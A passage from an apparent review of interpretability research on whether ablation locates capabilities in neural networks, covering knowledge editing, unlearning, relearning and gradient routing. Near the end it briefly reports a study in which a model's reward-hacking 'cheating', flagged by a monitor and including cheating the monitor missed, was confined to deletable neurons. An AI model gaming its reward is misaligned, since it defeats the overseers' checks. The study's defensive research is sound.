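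The second search adds little to the ablation result. The rest of the model was still running when the researchers ablated the 20 connections, so a backup that takes over automatically would already have kept faithfulness up. Searching again could mainly help find a backup that another part of the model was blocking.

The lack of a backup also does not show that these connections decide between animate and inanimate nouns. The matched prompts differ only in the verb, and a faithfulness of zero means that the model responds to "examined" as it would to "blinded". It may still be matching nouns to verbs correctly, but with the wrong verb. If the 20 connections carry nearly all the information about which verb was in the prompt, no other part of the model can compensate.

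Other results in the study fit this interpretation. The connection from the embedding to the first feed-forward layer is among the highest-ranked, but that layer contributes little directly to the final preference, which comes mostly from later feed-forward layers. Punzo and colleagues suggest that the first layer prepares or routes information about the verb. When the researchers used new sentences and replaced the common nouns with names, the circuits' accuracy was only 5–52%, compared with 84–94% for the full models. The study therefore gives good evidence that the top connections are necessary for this task, but weak evidence that animacy is located in them.

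### Three meanings of "located in"

"C is located in S" can mean that C causally depends on S, that S holds information C needs, or that S performs the computation. Ablation directly supports only the causal claim. If the result holds up under the controls, the network's success on the tested inputs depends on S having its normal values rather than the replacement values. This is useful to know, but the same kind of dependence exists when removing one transistor from a processor stops one video game from running.

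Information can be present in parts of a network that don't use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Jiang's experiments with larger models show that presence and causal influence can peak at different layers. In a 12-layer transformer fine-tuned to track bracket depth, a probe was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%), but removing the probe's direction did the most harm four layers earlier, where it lowered accuracy by 30 points. In a 24-layer Mamba model, the probe was again most accurate at the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 46 points four layers earlier. Jiang argues that such drops measure how sensitive the model is to one direction, not whether it needs the information.

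To say that a computation happens in S, one has to know S's inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for research on the inner workings of models. The researcher proposes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a set of units. An interchange intervention then gives those units the values they have on a different input, as counterfactual ablation does. But here the algorithm also predicts the exact answer the network should now give, and the share of correct predictions measures how well the algorithm fits.

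Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and fails when a set of units, S, is removed. The table compares four possible roles for S on the input 1, 2 and 3, where the right answer is 6. In the last column, S takes its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6.

| Role of S | Answer with S at zero | Answer with S from the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a and b | 3 | 12 |
| Passes on a + b after another part has added them | 3 | 12 |
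| Passes on b | 4 | 9 |
| Supplies a constant 1 that multiplies the total | 0 | 6 |

Setting S to zero makes the answer wrong in every row, so a researcher who records only accuracy cannot tell the four roles apart. The swap shows that S supplies a constant in the last row, and it distinguishes carrying b from carrying a + b, but it cannot distinguish adding two numbers from passing on their sum. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to intervene on the inputs to S. If S does the adding, changing only the incoming value of a from 1 to 4 should change its output from 3 to 6 and the final answer from 6 to 9. If S only passes on the sum, it receives no separate value of a to change.

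Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a much coarser abstraction in which two variables cause a third. This abstraction can show that the answer depends on the input and the condition of S, but it has no variable for what S computes. Ablation is more informative when combined with a specific hypothesis. In the addition example, the hypotheses predict wrong answers of 3, 4 and 0, so recording the damaged network's answer can rule out some of them without further experiments.

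## Whether locating a capability helps to edit or remove it

If a capability is located in a set of units S, changing S should change the capability, and removing S should remove it permanently. Either prediction can fail even when S passes the usual ablation tests. An edit elsewhere may work just as well, or the network may regain the capability after a little retraining. Researchers have tested the first prediction mainly on single facts, and the second on concepts and whole subjects.

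### Editing facts

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model, for example by making it claim that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by changing one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model loses the right answer, and then restore the internal values of a few layers from an undisturbed run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

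(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. The study edited 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, reproduces correctly, trying each edit at nine different layers. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in success each predictor explains.

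| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer probably explained much of the variation mostly because of failures at that one layer. That left little other variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

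An edit can succeed at a layer other than the one that produces the original answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 15 raises the logit for "Spain" by 3. An edit at layer 6 that raises the logit for "Sweden" by 10 will change the answer, even though layer 15 still raises the logit for "Spain". Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which an edit to one layer overrides what the others contribute.

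They also defend localization. They argue that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which may not be where an intervention would best change the answer. Tracing also drew attention to the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when applied at that token than at others. But if tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit cannot confirm a claim about location, and many earlier researchers had used edits for that purpose.

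### The same test in diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the comparison on models that do not write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps. The masks in these models hide tokens, not units. Tracing identified the same place as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

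Park and Jo then applied an edit to four layers at a time, moving through the network, and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, but only 0.33 in Dream, which has 7 billion. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked in much later layers. A fault in the tracing is unlikely to explain this, because gradient attribution and zero ablation both ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did.

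The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing one fact predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts from layer to layer, and used different facts for tracing and editing. Average tracing could identify a good layer for facts in general without showing which facts should be edited at a different layer. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out.

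An edit at a good location may still fail because of how it is made. When the new answer grew from one token to four, success fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA and from 98% to 89% in Llama 3. The LLaDA edit had been fitted with the whole answer blank, but the model also has to predict the remaining tokens when the answer is partly filled in. Fitting the edit to partly filled answers too, in the same layers, raised success on four-token answers to 73%. The original procedure reached only 39% when given the same extra computing time.

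### Finding and deleting memorized text

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes two benchmarks that Chang and colleagues (2024) built to test methods for locating memorized text. In INJ, the researchers put a text into known weights, so they can check directly whether a method finds those weights. In DEL, they remove the neurons that a method selects and test whether the model forgets the target text but keeps other memorized texts.

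Two of the methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from pruning. Hard Concrete is named after the distribution used for learned masks. Both located memorized text well, as did integrated gradients, and results on the two benchmarks were positively correlated. But with every method, it was hard to delete the target without harming other memorized texts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes the damage the same way.

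A method can therefore find neurons that a text depends on, but other texts may depend on them too. Masking individual weights might help, since Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks for particular facts harmed other facts less than their neuron masks did. INJ may also be easier than locating text that a model memorized in ordinary training, which doesn't confine the changes to a few weights.

### When a removed capability returns

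Unlearning means making a trained model lose unwanted knowledge or behaviour. Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots explored in 2024, does this by removing the neurons that matter most for the target. If the target is hazardous knowledge, a low score on tests of it straight after pruning isn't enough, because someone with access to the weights could restore the knowledge by retraining the model.

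*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports how pruned concepts return when a model is retrained. The researchers took models that had learned to recognize names of people, places and organizations, pruned the neurons most associated with a concept, and retrained the models until they regained their original performance. Concepts that had been in later layers reappeared in earlier ones, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar. Those neurons then represented a blend of old and new concepts.

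Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe this relearning as very quick and suggest that the pruning may have missed part of the relevant subnetwork. The rest of the network might contain a second copy of the capability, most of a copy that has lost a connection, or only related features from which training can quickly rebuild the capability. In the last case, the original claim about location could still be right, because it concerned the network before retraining changed its weights. The move to neurons with similar concepts fits rebuilding better than an untouched copy, but does not rule out a partial copy.

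A useful control is a model that never had the capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and measured how much retraining on biology they needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology articles. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps. An ordinary model treated with RMU, which unlearns a subject by corrupting the model's internal representations of it, needed only 50. Relearning biology from general knowledge alone would have taken much longer, so the treated model must have kept a great deal of it.

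Testing the model on material that the retraining did not teach gives further evidence. For example, Llama 2 recovered its English when Zhang and colleagues retrained it on Chinese. For facts, one could retrain the model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half. If the untaught facts return, the removal blocked access to them without deleting them, much as a few neurons blocked counting in Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

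### Choosing the location during training

Cloud and colleagues avoid the search by deciding in advance where a capability should go. In gradient routing, the network processes every training example normally, but a mask blocks some gradients on the way back. The mask depends on the example, so text about a chosen subject can be made to update only a designated part of certain layers. If a is a unit's activation and m its mask value, the network computes

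x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) equals a but passes no gradient back. The value of x is always a, while the gradient is multiplied by m. After training, the researchers delete the designated part.

In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 feed-forward dimensions in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those dimensions and fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text to repair it. Finally, they retrained it for up to 20 steps on two documents about hazardous biology. The table shows the rise in loss compared with the intact model.

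| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, leaving out the 20 tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The deletion was not specific, because it at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology. The remaining damage was concentrated in biology only after the repair, when it was nearly six times as large there as on general text. But the repair had also reversed most of the damage to biology. Two documents can teach very little virology, so most of that recovery must have come from the rest of the model.

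The damage beyond the 20 routed tokens fits an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the designated part has learned something from labelled text, it also helps predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject. In another of their models, routing only the token for "California" to one dimension of the residual stream also linked that dimension to "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

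### Selective gradient masking and its costs

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, which blocks updates to the weights themselves and leaves all other gradients unchanged. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
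| Labelled as biology | Normal | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Designated weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normal | All weights |

The middle row trains the rest of the model to work alone, which Cloud and colleagues' largest model had to learn after the deletion.

To measure how much knowledge leaks into the remaining weights, they trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering out only the labelled text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had 64 million weights.

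The next table gives the Wikipedia results as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The narrow filter removes biology articles from the training text, and the broad filter also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
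| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering gives better results than gradient masking on general subjects because the computation it saves is used to train on more general text. Gradient masking removes slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and harms performance in related sciences less than the broad filter does. The model trained with gradient masking needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the model trained with the broad filter. When the models were matched for general ability, its loss on biology fell faster at first than that of the model trained with the narrow filter, so part of the removal may have been superficial.

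Confining a subject to a small part of the network made it easier to remove but also harder to learn, which complicates the claim of localization. The masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the deletion. It had therefore learned the subject poorly, and much of the final 99% penalty reflects knowledge it never acquired. A looser version, with four times as many designated neurons and some weights open to all text, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards.

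In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module for each subject and let some of that subject's text update the shared weights too. They score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training computation that would give the same loss. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on average on topics whose modules were on, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On a topic whose module was off, the modular model still scored 0.61, and models trained without that topic's stories scored 0.65, presumably because other stories teach most of what a model needs to predict these. Roland and colleagues report that their method also stays close to filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. It needs one training run for any number of module combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run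 for each of the five they tested.

Routing can also work during fine-tuning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to a model with 8 billion weights and let examples that a monitor flagged as cheating update only one set. Deleting that set after training almost eliminated the cheating, including kinds that the monitor could not detect. This result depended on the routing, because deleting one set left much more cheating behind when both sets had learned from every example.

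These methods show that training can make a capability more local, but not that ordinary training does. They could also be a demanding test of mask searches, because the researchers know where most of the capability should be. For example, a search run on Shilov and colleagues' looser model before the deletion should select the neurons set aside for biology.
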